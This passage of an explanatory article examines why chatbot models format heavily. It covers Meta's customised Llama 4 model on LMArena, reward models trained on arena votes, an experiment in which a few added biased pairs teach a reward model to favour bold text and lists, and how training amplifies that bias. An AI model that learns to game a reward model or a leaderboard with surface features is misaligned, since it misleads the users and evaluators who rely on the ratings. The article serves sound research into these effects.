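Meta said it had entered a version optimised for chat and that it tests many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions. LMArena promised to tighten its policies and said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for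 human preference".

The case is good evidence that tuning a model to voters' tastes can move it many places up a leaderboard, but much weaker evidence about formatting, because nearly all of the experimental version's answers were also longer, warmer and chattier. When The Decoder switched on style control, the model fell only from second to fifth. It would probably have fallen much further if length and markdown explained the whole gap between the two versions.

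The rest of the gap may come from tone, emoji or better content. Style control may also correct too little for a model this unusual. Ranks are a crude measure here because many models had nearly equal scores.

### Votes as training data

Developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they train on people's choices as a substitute, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. They often use the choices to build a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual method is close to the one behind the leaderboard:

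$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big)$$

Here the reward model's score for answer A to prompt $x$, written $r(x, A)$, replaces a language model's strength. If the people who supplied the choices tended to pick answers with bold text, the reward model can predict their choices better by scoring such answers higher. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

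#### What do the votes reward?

Zhang and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in LMSYS's release of 55,000 arena conversations, of which 49,865 had a usable preference. Bold text, lists and some other features were more common in the preferred answers.

| Feature | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 192 words | 160 words |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% |
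| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When GPT-4 judged responses for AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 prompts, it favoured the same features as the human voters, usually more strongly. It also favoured emoji and links. The human voters favoured neither, and the small difference for links in their votes could easily be chance.

GPT-4 showed a much clearer preference when the two answers differed in only one feature. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emoji 87% and the one with a list 76%. A developer who replaces human voters with an AI judge may therefore get more formatting than people want.

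Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 English-language arena conversations from the summer of 2024 and found that structured formatting was the trait most strongly associated with winning, with a strength of 0.17. Verbosity came next at 0.16, then factual correctness at 0.11. A strength of 0.17 would mean the more structured answer won 58.5% of the time if the two answers always differed in structure, or 67% if they differed in half the conversations.

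These results don't show that voters care more about layout than about facts. The Gemini model that labelled the answers detects lists more reliably than errors, and the errors it misses weaken the measured association between votes and correctness. Neither study adjusts for which model wrote the answer, so both partly measure the habits of stronger models. Training a reward model on the same votes doesn't adjust for this either, unless the developer adds that step.

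Both studies began with a list of features to look for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a text's numerical representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked for the features that predict people's choices. In an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten of these features accounted for much of the predictable preference in the datasets studied. One of them was the use of several paragraphs with headers.

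Movva and colleagues found that LMArena's voters also tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples before training improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. Developers can evidently correct a preference they don't want to pass on, once they have found it. Refusals are often short and plain, so a reward model trained on votes against them may also learn to reward the headers and bold text in the winning answers.

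#### How little does it take?

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model learns to favour formatting. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers and removed those containing the formatting feature they wanted to study. They then added a few pairs in which the same answer appeared with and without the feature, always labelling the formatted version as preferred.

The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the formatted version in new pairs that were otherwise identical.

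| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The last row required about 500 pairs at most. For lists, about 100 pairs were enough to raise the figure from 51% to 71.5%.

Arena votes are a less concentrated source of bias than the added pairs, which differed only in formatting and always favoured the more formatted answer. Arena answers differ in many ways, and the more formatted one often loses. Zhang and colleagues had also removed any examples that might have countered this bias. Their experiment shows that a reward model can learn to favour formatting from very little data, but not how strong a bias it would learn from real votes.

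Training can then amplify the preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues had a Llama 3 model write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the Llama model to prefer the best. They did this with four reward models. Every resulting model used bold text and lists more often than the original, including the one whose reward model was trained without added biased pairs.

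A simple example shows why. Suppose a model uses bold text in 30% of its answers, and five answers to a prompt are equally good. If the reward model gives even a tiny bonus for bold text, it will choose an answer with bold text whenever there is one. The chance of at least one among five is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

The model used bold text in 30% of its answers, but 83% of the answers it is trained to imitate contain some. In practice the answers also differ in quality, so the effect would be smaller. However, training can repeat this step many times, and adding bold text is easier than improving an answer's content.

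#### Do companies train on arena data?

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on Arena. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to that model, even if it doesn't get the votes.

Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. On ArenaHard, a test made from arena prompts, increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The increase brought little benefit on other tasks.

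Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so its results are not direct evidence of how humans vote. The objection is fair, especially for formatting, which GPT-4 favours more strongly than human voters do. The model may also have improved mainly by learning what arena visitors tend to ask.

Companies seldom disclose what goes into their reward models, and neither the data access nor this experiment shows how much arena votes have influenced any commercial model.

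### Have models become more formatted?

Caoui counted the formatting in arena answers from two periods, June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. The last two columns of the table below give his averages divided by average answer length, to show whether formatting grew faster than answer length.

| Average per answer | 2024 | 2025 | 2024, per 1,000 tokens | 2025, per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
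| Headers | 0.72 | 3.39 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Bold passages | 6.23 | 17.95 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| Bulleted items | 5.00 | 14.50 | 8.9 | 14.6 |
| Numbered items | 3.52 | 4.62 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 | – | – |

Answers became longer and, apart from numbered lists, more densely formatted. The share with emoji rose from 2% to 15%, and the share with a table from 2% to 10%. Answers had probably been getting longer since 2023, because the average in LMSYS's data up to January 2024 was only 269 tokens.

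Some of the increase may come from changes in the prompts. Requests for practical guidance grew from 10% to 19% of English-language battles, while mathematics fell from 11% to 4%. The set of models also changed almost completely, and the 2025 data include the experimental Maverick. The averages describe what arena visitors saw, which may differ from what the companies' ordinary users saw.

To avoid the problem of changing prompts, Findeis and colleagues gave the same 500 prompts to successive Claude, GPT and Gemini models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found notable differences in the use of bold and italics both between and within the three families, whereas the companies became more alike in how much their models compliment the user. So the sharp rise between 2024 and 2025 doesn't seem to have continued as a single industry-wide trend.

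### How much of the gain comes from style?

Caoui's economic model distinguishes between the value people get from a model's abilities, as measured by benchmarks, and the value they get from its writing style. He compared the models available in July 2024 with those available in July 2025. The value to users rose by 38% if they could pick the best model for each prompt, and by 54% if they had to stay with one company.

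He attributes 39% of the gain in the first case and 42% in the second to the answers' style. The share was larger for practical guidance (44% in the first case) than for coding (29%).

These figures overestimate the gain from formatting because Caoui's "style" also includes tone, readability and length. He acknowledges that voters may prefer longer answers because they are more complete.

His published averages allow a rough comparison of the effects of length and formatting. Multiplying the change in each feature by voters' average preference for it gives about 0.25 in log-odds for length and about 0.11 for bold text, headers, lists, tables and emoji combined. If voters compared an average 2025 answer with an equally good one from 2024, the extra length alone would give the newer answer a 56% chance of winning, and the extra formatting alone would give it about 53%.

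Part of the 39% is also the value of being able to choose between styles. To remove the effect of style, Caoui gave every 2025 model the same average 2024 style. This removes the change in style since 2024, but it also removes users' choice between models that write differently, which they already had in 2024.

People may value that choice highly because their tastes differ. Caoui estimates an average taste for bold text of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.68 across people. If tastes follow a normal distribution, as he assumes, about 44% of people would prefer less bold text. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since the data contain only about two battles per user in 2024 and little more than one per session in 2025. But if it is roughly right, training every model on pooled votes would give many people more bold text than they want.

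### Other reasons models format heavily

Arena voters are only one possible reason models use headers, lists and bold text. Caoui points out that developers shape a model's style through the examples they train it on, their instructions to paid annotators and their own guidelines, such as OpenAI's public specification of how its models should behave. A company might ask for headers and lists because its designers think this formatting makes answers easier to use.

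Annotators outside the arenas like formatting too. Findeis and colleagues also examined MultiPref, a research dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. The preference for structured formatting had a strength of 0.22 to 0.23 among the experts, 0.25 to 0.26 among the non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4-Turbo. A developer could therefore train a model to format heavily without any arena votes, by using the judgments of any of these groups. These figures are only roughly comparable with the arena's 0.17, because the prompts and models were different.

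Software settings can also affect how models format their answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini included a table in roughly 30% to 40% of their arena answers, according to Caoui, but they often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used.

Companies that faced the same voters also made different choices. In Caoui's data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used a table in 24% of its answers, while Anthropic's models rarely used one and wrote shorter answers. If arena votes were the main influence on formatting, these companies' models would probably format their answers more alike, unless some companies cared much less than others about their leaderboard rank. Sean Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, says that AI companies know well that voters reward long, friendly answers with emoji. His main example, Maverick, shows that one company acted on this knowledge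 but is little evidence about the others.
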